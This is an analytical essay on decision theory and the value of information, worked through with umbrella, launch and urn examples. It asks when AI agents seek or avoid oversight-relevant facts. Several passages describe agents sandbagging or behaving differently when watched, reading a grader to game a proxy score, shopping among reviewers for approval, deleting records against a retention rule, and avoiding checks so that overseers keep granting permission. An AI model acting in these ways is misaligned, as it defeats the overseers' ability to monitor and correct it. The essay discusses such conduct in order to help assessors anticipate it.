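# Why an AI agent might seek or avoid new information, and what finding out costs it

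## Stating the question: which agent, which information, which choice

Decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, treats finding something out as a choice like any other. A doctor can order a test before prescribing or prescribe straight away. Philosophers and statisticians have been proving results about when it is better to find out first since at least the 1930s. The question now also concerns AI systems that act on their own, because some of what such a system could find out is oversight-relevant information, meaning facts about what its supervisors want, whether they are watching, how they grade its work, and whether they would regard its next act as safe. A system may seek, ignore or avoid this information, and the people responsible for it would like to know in advance which it will do.

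### Agents, options and expected utility

In this report, an agent is anything that chooses one of several options based on its beliefs and preferences. It may be a person, a firm or a piece of software.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She puts the probability of rain at 0.6. Her utilities, which are numbers for how much she prefers each outcome, are 10 for staying dry without an umbrella, 5 for staying dry with one, and 0 for getting wet. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes the umbrella.

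An agent's utilities need not be selfish, and they represent how strongly it prefers one outcome to another as well as how it ranks them. If the three utilities were changed to 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes would stay in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would now have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. So an assessor who knows only how an agent ranks the outcomes cannot yet tell what it will choose, or how much it would give up to find something out.

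Suppose the walker can look out of the window before she decides. Her prior, the set of probabilities she holds before looking, is 0.5 for a dark sky and rain, 0.1 for a dark sky and no rain, 0.1 for a clear sky and rain later, and 0.3 for a clear sky and no rain. She sees a clear sky. The standard rule for updating is conditionalization. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, this means setting the probability of every possibility the evidence excludes to zero, then scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. The dark-sky probabilities become zero, and 0.1 and 0.3 become 0.25 and 0.75. Leaving the umbrella is now worth 7.5 and taking it is worth 5, so she leaves it. A dark sky would have raised the probability of rain to about 0.83, and she would have taken it. Looking is useful to her because one of the two things she might see would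 change what she does.

It is reasonable to doubt that AI systems choose in this way. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, models AI agents in these terms but grants that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximizing expected utility. The vocabulary is still useful as a standard for comparison. Here, saying that software "wants" some information means only that its choices reveal a preference for getting the information over going without it.

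### Three claims that people run together

People often say that a capable agent will be open to evidence, that it will have reason to want evidence, and that getting evidence means giving something up. These claims are often all true at once, so it is easy to move from one to another without noticing.

Openness to evidence is the disposition to change one's beliefs, and therefore one's choices, when the evidence warrants it. The walker can be fully open to evidence and still have no reason to look up the weather in a city she will never visit, even for free. She would believe the forecast, but it would not affect anything she does.

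An agent can also want evidence without being open to changing its mind. A trial lawyer reads the other side's documents to find lines that help her client, and nothing in them will change her view of who should win. People with no client to serve can do the same through confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes. *Open mindedness as a corrective virtue* presents open-mindedness as the remedy for this habit. Kwong (2015) discusses an account on which an arguer who hears her opponent out, with no real possibility of changing her mind, is only going through the motions.

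The cost of information is also separate from whether the agent trusts it or can use it. A walker who distrusts all forecasters and has no use for a paid forecast for that same distant city would still have to pay to get it.

A language model can respond well to safety evidence and still often fail to look for it. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, put models in charge of launching a product and let them choose whether to inspect safety evidence first. In the condition that offered them a named report, OpenAI's o3 inspected it in 48.3% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 96.3%. When o3 did look and the finding called for a halt, it responded correctly in 88% of cases. These were written scenarios with points for payoffs, so the rates may not carry over to real deployments. They still show that a safety test will miss a model that seldom looks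 for bad news if it only measures how the model responds when given it.

### Four kinds of oversight-relevant information

Suppose a company tells a coding agent to delete old customer records from a database. The agent could look into several different things first. Whether looking into each one is welcome depends on what the agent would do with the answer, how it would get it, and what it would give up in the process.

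An agent might seek or avoid information about what its overseers want. The company may want the records gone, or may only want them in cheaper storage. The agent could ask, or read the discussion that led to the request. A human's reply, even a bare yes or no, is evidence about her preferences, and *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses this point in a model where a machine may act, stop or let a human decide. An agent that avoided the information would go ahead without asking because it expected a no. But not asking is efficient when the instructions already settle the matter, and an agent that asks about every file wastes its supervisor's time. One that reads her private mail to learn her wishes has overstepped. Neth notes that a proposal can change the preferences of the person who hears it, which raises the worry that an agent might steer people toward wants that are easier to satisfy.

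A second question is whether anyone is watching or testing the agent. The agent could try to learn whether the database is live or a test copy, and whether anyone reads the logs. This can easily look suspicious, because an agent that behaves well only under observation needs to know when it is being observed. Tafveez cites earlier studies in which models adapted their behavior to oversight and to signs of evaluation, for instance by sandbagging (deliberately doing worse on a test of ability). The models in those studies already had the relevant information, so the results are evidence of how models react to it, not of whether they would look for it. An agent can also have good reasons to look. Before deleting records, it should check which database it is connected to, and an agent that avoids checking so that it can keep assuming nothing is real is more dangerous than one that checks. If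 the agent would act the same way in either case, it doesn't need to find out.

An agent may also seek or avoid information about how its work is scored. Suppose an automatic check awards points for disk space freed. Reading the scoring rule can help the agent understand the job, but it can equally help the agent collect points by deleting large files that nobody asked it to touch. The score is a proxy for what the overseers want and can diverge from it, so an agent may know one without knowing the other. Avoiding this information can also be good or bad. An agent that doesn't open the grader's code may be showing restraint, while one that doesn't read its poor marks is avoiding correction.

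The last kind of information is whether the planned act is safe and permitted. For example, there may be no backup, or a retention rule may forbid the deletion. The agent seeks this information by opening the policy or running the check. People sometimes avoid such knowledge because having it would create a duty or remove an excuse, a pattern called strategic ignorance. Tafveez designed the scenarios to reveal this pattern in models if they had it. Skipping a check can also be reasonable. All four models in that study inspected less often when the possible problem was less severe, with o3 going from 89% for high-severity problems to 15% for negligible ones. An agent can also seek information without being cautious. If it asks one reviewer after another until one approves, it is looking for permission and learns very little about safety.

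### Curiosity as an end, information as a means

In all these cases the agent seeks information because it helps with something else. People often seek it because they enjoy finding out, and some expect any sufficiently intelligent machine to do the same. They argue that a mind that did not enjoy discovery would get stuck in old habits and miss facts whose use nobody could have foreseen. According to *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, some even hope that a curious AI would keep humans around because there is so much to learn about them. If intelligence did bring a love of discovery, an assessor could expect an agent to seek many kinds of information, including facts about oversight, whatever its other goals.

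In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply that this is a false dilemma. An agent that takes no joy in discovery can still estimate what a piece of information is likely to be worth and pursue it when the estimate is high enough. The hard case for them is an odd-looking patch of dirt with treasure underneath. Nothing about the patch suggests that digging would be worthwhile, so it seems a calculating agent would walk past where a curious person might dig. They answer that the agent can study past cases in which idle poking turned up something useful and form a policy from them, such as always investigating a strange squawk in the bathroom, and investigating discolored ground when doing so takes little effort. Human curiosity is not especially good at picking out useful information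 either. The mathematics of lightning often bores students, though it has far more practical value than stories about Thor.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider whether describing the pleasure of curiosity could persuade such an agent to become curious. They imagine a machine whose only aim is to fill the universe with titanium cubes. The machine can correctly predict that if it rebuilt itself to care about happiness, it would be glad afterwards. It can also predict that spending resources on happiness would mean fewer cubes, so it would reject the change because it judges by its present aim. Similarly, an agent that already allows for the unforeseen uses of information gains nothing by wanting information for its own sake, and might waste time on useless puzzles.

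The reply argues convincingly that an AI may need to behave curiously to get anything done without valuing curiosity as an end. It has less support for its prediction that a superintelligence would most likely decide what to investigate by calculation. That prediction rests on a general pressure toward efficiency and on the agent's ability to change its own drives. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves stress that "most likely" does not mean "guaranteed", and they allow that language models may end up with useful strategies mixed into their final goals, as humans did. An AI rewarded for exploring early in training might keep its own instincts about what to investigate.

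A love of discovery would not make an agent safe, either. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* describes an AI that passes every test of curiosity but aims to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it might empty the solar system, because an empty one is easy to know completely. For an assessor, the practical difference is that an agent that loves discovery will look for facts it has no use for, while one that treats information as a means will not.

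The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that nearly all agents would, to some degree, want information as a means to their goals. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Better reasoning is one such goal, and he expects agents to value many kinds of information for similar reasons. For example, accurate information about the world would help both a machine that makes paperclips and one that treats malaria.

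Bostrom attached a good many exceptions:

- Much information is irrelevant to anything the agent will decide.
- An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need to know things itself.
- Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, and more to store and process.
- An agent's final goals may include staying ignorant of certain facts.
- Among other agents, it may do better not knowing, because of commitments it has made, signals it sends, or preferences others have about what it knows.

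The sea squirt is an example of an animal that cuts back on thinking. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. Several reasons for an agent not to seek information apply directly to oversight. A coding agent whose supervisor reliably catches mistakes has less reason to look for them, and one that has promised not to look at the test answers has a reason to leave them alone.

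Later work has both strengthened and narrowed the claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) presents formal results that cover information as one convergent goal among others. These results are closely related to Good's theorem, which says that free information never has negative expected value for an agent that maximizes expected utility, but the paper grants that information is almost never literally free. This matters because something can be well worth having but not worth pursuing. In a draft reply to Bostrom, J. Dmitri Gallow writes that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take. Gallow also models agents with randomly drawn desires and finds no general bias toward cognitive enhancement. That result counts for less here because developers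 train systems for particular work, a concern that Gallow calls fair but sets aside.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that agents may have many goals, so showing that something serves one goal does not show that it serves the whole set. His point is about self-preservation, but it also applies to information. A fact that would help the coding agent finish sooner might be in a file that its concern for privacy gives it reason to leave closed. Bostrom's claim is best used as a starting presumption. We can expect an agent to want information that bears on its goals, then check whether anything cancels that expectation.

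### The order of steps

An assessor first specifies the agent, the piece of information and the choice in question. "Does it seek information about oversight?" is too broad to answer, because the same coding agent may always check for a backup before deleting records but never ask whether the company wants them deleted.

1. Work out what the information would be worth if it were free. If no possible answer would alter the best choice, the agent has no practical reason to look, and there is little point in counting costs.
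2. Check whether evidence would in fact change this agent's mind, or whether it would read the retention rule and delete the records anyway.
3. Count what finding out costs, including any risk that the answer halts a task the agent is set on finishing.
4. Judge separately whether an agent that wants to hear from a human would also accept her decision.
5. Find out what the agent and its overseers each know already, and where else the agent could get the same fact.
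6. Consider whether a different design would change what the agent wants to know.
7. Test the actual system, because everything before this step is a prediction.

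## Working out what free information is worth

The value of information is how much more an agent expects to get if it learns the information before choosing than if it chooses now. This value is calculated before subtracting any costs of getting the information.

Information is free here if getting it changes neither the agent's options nor how good or bad each outcome is. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, takes a counterexample from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry, and when he needs it he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago, which used it up. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, mention a friend who offers to tell you how your novel ends, which could make it less enjoyable to read.

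### Good's theorem and its proof

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved the theorem mentioned earlier, that free information never has negative expected value for an expected-utility maximizer. He was answering a puzzle about a horse race raised by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Torsell (2024) retells it in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Some philosophers hold that a probability is a logical relation between a claim and evidence. On that view, a bettor who knows only who the jockey is and one who knows much more about the race can both have the correct probability of a win, each relative to what he knows. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer the probability that rests on more evidence. Good answered that a bettor can expect to choose at least as well with it, and often better.

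Suppose an agent must pick one act *a* from a fixed menu. P(s) is its prior probability that the world is in state s, and u(a, s) is the utility of the act in that state. Before the agent learns anything, the expected utility of an act is the sum over all states:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × u(a, s)

The agent can also run a free experiment that will end in exactly one of several results, e, each with probability P(e). After seeing the result it conditionalizes, and the expected utility of each act becomes:

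EU(a | e) = Σₛ P(s | e) × u(a, s)

In both cases the agent takes the best act by its own lights at the time. The two quantities to compare are therefore:

V(now) = maxₐ EU(a)

V(learn) = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e)

Good's theorem is that V(learn) ≥ V(now). The proof takes four steps.

1. The prior probability of a state is the average of the probabilities it might have after the experiment, so P(s) = Σₑ P(e) × P(s | e). It follows that EU(a) = Σₑ P(e) × EU(a | e) for every act.
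2. Let b be the act that is best now. Then V(now) = Σₑ P(e) × EU(b | e).
3. After any result, b is still on the menu, so the best act at that point is at least as good as b. In symbols, maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ EU(b | e).
4. Multiply both sides by P(e) and add up over all the results. The left side is then V(learn) and the right side is V(now).

The advantage of learning comes from the third step. An agent can always ignore what it learned and do what it would have done anyway, so on average it cannot lose by looking. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) explains that V(learn) is strictly higher if the agent gives some probability to a result after which b would no longer be best.

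The theorem is about averages, so true evidence can still lead an agent to a worse result. In one of Pettigrew's examples, the weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, while going out is worth 14 if it's sunny, 6 if it's windy and 1 if it's rainy. Going out is worth 7 on average, so you would stay in. Then you learn, correctly, that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so you go, and if the day is windy you get 6 instead of 8. Before you know whether it's sunny or windy, the chance of gaining 6 on a sunny day outweighs the equal chance of losing 2 on a windy one.

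Pettigrew shows that the theorem also holds when the agent does not yet know what it will have to decide, provided that the agent takes account of which decision it faces once that becomes clear. So an agent can have reason to read a policy before it knows which of its tasks the policy will affect.

Several people had the idea before Good. Frank Ramsey proved a version in the 1920s in a two-page note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published closely related arguments in 1931. In 1951, David Blackwell extended the result to comparisons between experiments, and Leonard Savage proved it independently in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

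### A launch decision with a free check

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to launch a product. A successful launch is worth 100, a failed launch is worth −150, and not launching is worth 0. A free check will show for certain whether the launch would fail. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the launch failing.

If the agent launches at once, its expected payoff is 100(1 − p) − 150p, which is 100 − 250p. If it checks first, it launches only when the launch would succeed, so its expected payoff is 100(1 − p). The value of the check depends on what the agent would do without it.

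| Chance of failure | Launch at once | Check first | Value of the check if the agent must otherwise launch | Value of the check if the agent could also decline unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 | 90 | 15 | 15 |
| 40% | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 70% | −75 | 30 | 105 | 30 |

If the agent's only alternative to checking is to launch at once, the check is worth 150p, where p is the chance of failure. It saves the agent 150 whenever the launch would have failed, so its value rises with the risk. An agent that can also decline to launch without checking would do so whenever the chance of failure is above 40%. At 70%, it would already decline, so the check is useful only because there is a 30% chance it will reveal that the launch would succeed, which is worth 100.

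The agent gains 75, the difference between 105 and 30, from being allowed not to launch. Good's theorem compares choosing from a menu now with choosing from the same menu later. When checking is the only way to get permission to stop, the 105 includes both the value of the information and the value of that permission. An assessor who sees an agent run many checks on risky launches should therefore find out whether it could have stopped without them. If it could not, the checks may be better evidence that it wanted to stop than that it wanted the information.

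For an agent that is free to decline, the check is worth most at 40%, where launching and declining are equally good. Skyrms explains this pattern with a graph. The horizontal axis is the probability of a result, and a bent line shows the expected utility of the best act at each probability. A straight line joins the two ends of the bent line and shows the expected utility of learning the result before acting. The value of learning is the vertical distance between the two lines, which is zero at both ends because the agent is already certain there.

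The p in these calculations is the agent's own probability, so an agent that is sure its plan is safe will see no value in a safety check, even a free and perfect one. Suppose the agent puts the chance of failure at 1% and its overseers, who have better evidence, put it at 40%. Without the check, the agent would launch, so the check is worth 1.5 by its own estimate and 60 by theirs. An assessor who uses her own, higher estimate of the risk will expect the agent to check more than it does.

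### When no finding could change the choice

Information has no value in Good's sense if the same act would be best after every result the agent thinks possible. A check that bears directly on the danger can still have no value in this sense, if it is too weak to change which act is best.

Suppose the prior chance of failure is 10% and the check is right 80% of the time, whether or not the launch would fail. A bad verdict then puts the estimated chance of failure at about 31%. Launching is the better choice whenever that chance is below 40%, so the agent launches whatever the verdict, and the check is worth nothing. If the check were right 90% of the time, a bad verdict would put the chance at 50%, so the agent would not launch, and the check would be worth 4.5.

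The value can also be zero because of the options the agent already has. Pettigrew points out that learning helps by letting the agent do different things in different circumstances, so it adds nothing if the agent's options are rich enough to do that already. Suppose the launch system automatically and harmlessly blocks any launch that would fail. Pressing the button then yields 100 if the product is sound and 0 if it isn't, which is the best the agent could do by checking first. Skipping the check in that setting doesn't show that the agent is careless about safety.

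### Clear and garbled signals

Good's theorem compares having some information with having none. An agent more often has to choose between sources, such as a full policy and a colleague's summary of it. Blackwell worked out when one source is better than another for every purpose.

Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, explains the idea with a teacher who writes an exam date on a piece of paper. Ben, who has poor eyesight, copies it onto another piece. His copy can't tell anyone more about the date than the original does. It is a garbling of the original, meaning that one could reproduce it by starting from the original and adding noise, where the noise itself carries no information about the date. More exactly, suppose one source gives result e in state s with probability P(e | s), and another gives result f with probability Q(f | s). The second is a garbling of the first if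 there are fixed probabilities g(f | e), which do not depend on the state, such that:

Q(f | s) = Σₑ g(f | e) × P(e | s)

One weather forecaster is right 90% of the time and another is right 80% of the time. If you reverse the better forecaster's prediction at random one time in eight, the resulting forecast is right 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 80% of the time. So the worse forecast is a garbling of the better one, equivalent to the better one with noise added, but adding noise to the worse forecast can't produce the better one.

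Blackwell showed that a free source is worth at least as much as any garbling of it to every expected-utility maximizer in every decision. The argument is much like Good's. Anyone who has the clear signal could add the noise herself and then act as she would have acted on the garbled one. Conversely, if one source is not a garbling of another, it is worth more than the other in some decision.

Many pairs of sources have no ranking that holds for every agent. In the launch example, suppose a strict check flags every launch that would fail but also flags 20% of sound ones, while a lenient check never flags a sound launch but misses 20% of the failures. Neither is a garbling of the other. At a 10% chance of failure, the lenient check is worth 12 and the strict one nothing, because the strict check's flags are too likely to be false alarms to justify cancelling the launch. At 70%, the strict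 check is worth 24 and the lenient one 9. To predict which check an agent will prefer, an assessor therefore needs to know the agent's prior and what it has at stake, as well as the quality of the checks.

Ye notes that the ranking also depends on the question. The 90% forecaster is the better guide to the weather but a worse guide to what the 80% forecaster will predict. This matters when an agent's score is only a proxy for what its overseers want. A thorough safety audit may be the best evidence of whether a plan is safe, but a quick look at the automatic grader is better evidence of the score the plan will get. An agent that cares about its score could skip the audit and look at the grader, and by its own standards it would be using free information well.

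### Risk weighting

So far the agent has maximized expected utility, chosen alone, and received tidy evidence. If any of these conditions changes, it may show information aversion, a preference not to learn something even though learning it is free.

Some agents give extra weight to the worst that could happen. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory of such agents, called risk-weighted expected utility. As Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) describe it in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, the calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. In ordinary expected utility, the weight is the probability itself. For a cautious agent it is smaller, and their main example is the square of the probability.

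Suppose such an agent can read a free preliminary report before it decides whether to launch. Before it reads the report, the chance of failure is 35%. Half the time the report is favorable and the chance falls to 20%. Otherwise the report is unfavorable and the chance rises to 50%. Without the report, an ordinary expected-utility maximizer would launch and expect 12.5. If it reads the report first, it launches only when the report is favorable. Launching is then worth 50, and this happens half the time, so it expects 25 overall. It therefore values the report at the difference, 12.5.

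The cautious agent calculates differently:

- If it launches without reading, the value is −150 + 250 × 0.65², or about −44. It would rather decline and get 0.
- If it reads a favorable report, launching is worth −150 + 250 × 0.8² = 10, so it will launch.
- If it reads an unfavorable report, launching is worth −150 + 250 × 0.5² = −87.5, so it will decline.

To the agent now, reading the report is a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 150, a 50% chance of 0 and a 40% chance of gaining 100. That gamble is worth −150 + 150 × 0.9² + 100 × 0.4² = −12.5. Deciding now not to launch is worth 0, so the agent turns down the free report. It foresees that good news would lead it to launch, which it would rather not do by its present standards.

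Here the refusal keeps the product off the market, but the same rule can also lead an agent to launch without checking the risk. Suppose the chance of failure is 20%, and a report would move it to 15% or 25% with equal probability. For the cautious agent, launching at once is worth 10. It would decline to launch after bad news, which makes reading first worth about −3.6, so it launches without reading. An expected-utility maximizer would launch whatever the report said and would have no reason to refuse it.

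The economist Peter Wakker traced the problem in 1988 to the independence axiom, a principle of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, a preference between two plans should not depend on what happens in circumstances where both plans lead to the same result. In the first launch example, "always decline" and "launch only after good news" both mean declining when the news is bad. The cautious agent prefers the first plan, but once it has good news, it prefers to launch. If it reads the report, it will therefore follow the plan it now ranks lower. Ye sets out Wakker's argument that violating the axiom leads agents to refuse free information in this way.

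Lara Buchak argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that gathering evidence is risky because the evidence may be misleading, as when a favorable report precedes a failed launch. For an expected-utility maximizer, the prospect of helpful evidence always makes up for this risk, but it may not for an agent that puts more weight on bad outcomes.

Ye's solution is an agent that is certain to follow the plan it judged best beforehand. Such an agent never loses by having more information, whatever its attitude to risk. Campbell-Moore and Salow call this kind of solution somewhat trivial, and in the launch example the agent would indeed read the favorable report and still decline. The solution also requires the agent to stick to its plan after its preferences have changed, and an assessor would need evidence that the system can do that.

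### Imprecise probabilities and ambiguity aversion

When an agent doesn't have enough information to settle on a single probability, its beliefs can be represented by a set of probability functions. Bradley and Steele show how such an agent can end up paying to avoid free evidence.

Ten black and ten white marbles are divided between two urns, ten to each, but you don't know how many of each color are in either urn. A fair coin flip determines which urn a marble is drawn from. You can take a bet that pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is 50% however the marbles are divided, so the bet has an expected value of 1. If you first learn which urn was chosen, that urn might hold anything from no black marbles to ten, so your probability of black spreads from 50% to a range of 0 to 100%, which is called dilation. The expected value of the bet now lies anywhere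 between −1 and 3.

The agent's choice then depends on its decision rule. One common rule, gamma-maximin, is to choose the option whose lowest possible expected value is highest. An agent that follows it would refuse the bet after learning which urn it was, because refusing is worth 0 and the bet might be worth −1. Before learning, the agent therefore values finding out at 0, compared with 1 for not finding out, so it would pay any amount less than 1 to stay ignorant.

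An AI agent could be in the same situation with its reviewers. It might know that two reviewers together approve exactly half of its proposals, but know nothing about how strict each one is. If it learned which of them was on duty, its estimate of the chance of approval would widen from exactly 50% to a range of 0 to 100%.

Economists and statisticians have often taken such refusals of free information as evidence against the rules that produce them. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* quotes Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who objected in 2009 to theories of ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones. They argued that these theories justify a dislike of information that most economists would find absurd. Joseph Kadane and his co-authors wrote in 2008 that they knew of only one theory that never requires or permits paying to avoid free data: ordinary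 Bayesian decision theory with a single prior that meets certain technical conditions.

Bradley and Steele defend a permissive rule that excludes an option only when some alternative is better according to every probability function in the agent's set. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, although it may allow the agent to do so. An assessor therefore cannot predict from the rule alone whether the agent will look at the evidence.

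### Acts that are correlated with the state of the world

Good's proof assumes that the probability of each state stays the same whichever act the agent picks. Ernest Adams and Roger Rosenkrantz showed in 1980 that the theorem can fail without this assumption. Skyrms illustrates the failure with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes.

One box is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in it if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose she is right 90% of the time. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an act by what the world is probably like given that the agent performs it. Taking only the opaque box is then worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000, so the agent takes one box.

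Now the predictor offers the agent a free look inside the opaque box and adds that she is just as accurate for people who accept. Once the agent has looked, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever it saw, so it knows in advance that looking will make it take both. Taking both is strong evidence that the opaque box is empty. The agent refuses the offer because it expects $101,000 if it looks and $900,000 if it doesn't.

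Causal decision theory, which counts only what an act would bring about, recommends taking both boxes from the start, so its followers lose nothing by looking. Skyrms proves that Good's theorem also holds for causal theories as long as the experiment only gives information about the state of the world. Patrick Maher found in 1990 that correlations between acts and states can cause problems for causal theories too, so switching theories does not entirely remove the exception. Developers could put an AI agent in a similar position by running a copy of it through a decision first, then setting the agent's permissions based on what the copy did.

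### Evidence that does not form a partition

In Good's proof, the results of each experiment form a partition, meaning that each possibility belongs to exactly one result. Real evidence can overlap, and then even an expected-utility maximizer that conditionalizes perfectly may do better not to look.

Ye describes a clock with one hand and four unmarked positions. You can tell where the hand is pointing only to within one position on either side. If it is at 1, you learn that it is at 4, 1 or 2. Two of those three are even, so you become two-thirds confident that the number is even, though it is odd. Likewise, if the number is even, you become two-thirds confident that it is odd. Suppose someone offers you bets on odd and on even, each of which gains 0.4 if you are right and loses 0.6 if you are wrong. You would refuse both bets without looking, but after looking you would always take the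 one that loses.

The philosopher Das argues in *The Value of Biased Information* that the trap does not depend on blurry eyesight. Suppose you are about to look at a wall and smell it. You are 99% sure that it is red and made of sandalwood. There is a 0.5% chance that it is white under a red light, and a 0.5% chance that it is ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it, but you know that at most one of these tricks is in play. Das assumes that when you see a red wall in normal light, your evidence is that the wall is red, and not merely that it looks red. If everything is genuine, you become certain of it. If the wall is white, your sense of smell still tells you that it is sandalwood, which rules out the perfume and raises your confidence that everything is genuine to about 99.5%. If the wood is ordinary, your sight rules out the white wall, and your confidence rises by the same amount.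 So your confidence that everything is genuine goes up whatever the truth is.

Suppose you must now choose between a bet that pays 1 if everything is genuine and a sure payment of 0.9925. At 99% confidence, you prefer the sure payment. You know you would switch to the bet after looking, and by your present estimate the switch would cost you 0.0025 on average. Das calls an inquiry biased if it is certain to raise your confidence in some claim, and he proves that for any biased inquiry there is some decision in which you should refuse to look.

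An agent could run into this problem when it checks whether a change has both a valid approval and a passing test, if either record might be wrong without any sign of it. One remedy is for the agent to use only the records' appearance as evidence. "The log displays an approval" is true in all these cases, so reading the log would leave the agent's confidence at 99%, which is correct. Philosophers dispute whether people can always limit themselves to this kind of evidence. It may be easier for software that keeps an exact copy of its inputs, although the software must still draw the right conclusions from them.

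### When other people learn it too

An agent with ordinary preferences can also have reason to oppose free information because of how others will respond to it. In 1971, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a case in which public news prevents trades that would have benefited everyone.

Suppose one of two neighboring farms will flood this year, and each is equally likely to flood. The dry farm will earn 100 and the flooded farm nothing. Both farmers are risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the money they receive. If they agree in advance to split whatever the dry farm earns, each gets 50, with a utility of about 7.1. But if they learn from a reliable forecast which farm will flood before they sign, the owner of the dry farm will refuse. Before the forecast is broadcast, each farmer then has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, for an expected utility of 5, so both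 would prefer that it not be broadcast.

This doesn't contradict Good's theorem. A farmer who saw the forecast in secret would gain from it. She would refuse to share if her own farm was safe and sign if it was not, which is worth about 8.5 as long as her neighbor suspects nothing. A public forecast hurts her because her neighbor learns the same thing and her options change.

Oversight often resembles the public case. A supervisor may give an agent blanket permission for a group of tasks because they are safe on average. If a free check sorted the safe tasks from the risky ones and both the supervisor and the agent saw the results, the supervisor would withdraw permission for the risky ones. An agent that wanted to finish every task would therefore prefer that nobody ran the check. Unlike the farmers, the supervisor and the agent would disagree about whether to run it, because the supervisor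 gains from the results. An assessor should therefore find out who else will see an answer before predicting whether an agent will want it.

### Could designers simply avoid these decision rules?

A referee suggested to Neth that if sensitivity to risk and ambiguity can make an agent refuse to learn about its overseers' wishes, developers could choose not to build agents with that sensitivity. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth calls this objection reasonable but replies that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity, and may want AI agents acting for them to share those attitudes.

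Developers can get much of that caution without giving up Good's theorem, because expected utility theory lets them make an agent dislike failure as much as they want. Suppose the penalty for a failed launch is 1,500 instead of 150. At a 10% chance of failure, the agent will no longer launch without checking, and the perfect check is now worth 90 to it instead of 15. The heavier penalty makes this agent more careful and also gives it more reason to check. But changing the penalty can't reproduce every cautious preference. In a case that Campbell-Moore and Salow discuss, many people take a certain $1,000 over a gamble with a slightly higher average payoff, but choose the riskier of two gambles when neither offers a sure gain. No assignment of utilities to the amounts of money fits both choices.

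For the narrower purpose of getting an agent to check before it acts, the objection seems right to me as a default: designers should put the caution in the penalties unless there is a strong reason to put it in the decision rule. But it depends on developers choosing the rule. A language model's habits of choice come from training, and some of its training text was written by people who dislike risk and ambiguity. So an assessor would have to test for these attitudes even if nobody meant to build them in.

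The objection also does not rule out several of the exceptions, because the clock, the wall and the flooded farm all involve agents that maximize expected utility. Neth argues that even such an agent, with precise probabilities and evidence that forms a partition, can have reason to refuse free information if it is not certain that it will update correctly.

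## Checking whether evidence would change the agent's mind

Information that is free, relevant and worth having can still make no difference to the agent that gets it. Good's theorem assumes that the agent will update on what it learns and act on the update. An assessor has to check whether the system would update, and whether it would then act accordingly.

In formal terms, an agent is open to evidence if it meets three conditions:

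- It gives a probability above zero to every live possibility, meaning every possibility that its evidence has not ruled out.
- When evidence arrives, its probabilities move as the evidence warrants, which in the standard theory means by conditionalization.
- It then picks the act that is best by its new probabilities, even if it had settled on another.

Suppose the coding agent is about to delete the customer records, and a retention rule forbids it. The agent might be certain that no such rule exists. It might read the rule and convince itself that an exception applies. Or it might accept that the rule applies and delete the records anyway. The agent deletes the records in all three cases, but developers would have to fix each fault differently. The third may not be a failure of openness to evidence. An agent that cares only about disk space loses nothing by its own standards when it breaks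 the rule, so the evidence gives it no reason to choose differently, and developers would need to fix its goal.

### Why a zero never recovers

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e)

If P(h) is zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever the evidence. Suppose the agent wonders whether the database is live or a test copy. It finds several signs that the database is live, such as a log-in from this morning. Each sign is nine times as likely in a live database as in a test copy, and the signs are independent given which kind of database it is.

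| Prior probability that the database is live | After one sign | After three signs | After seven signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| One in a million | 0.0009% | 0.07% | 83% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

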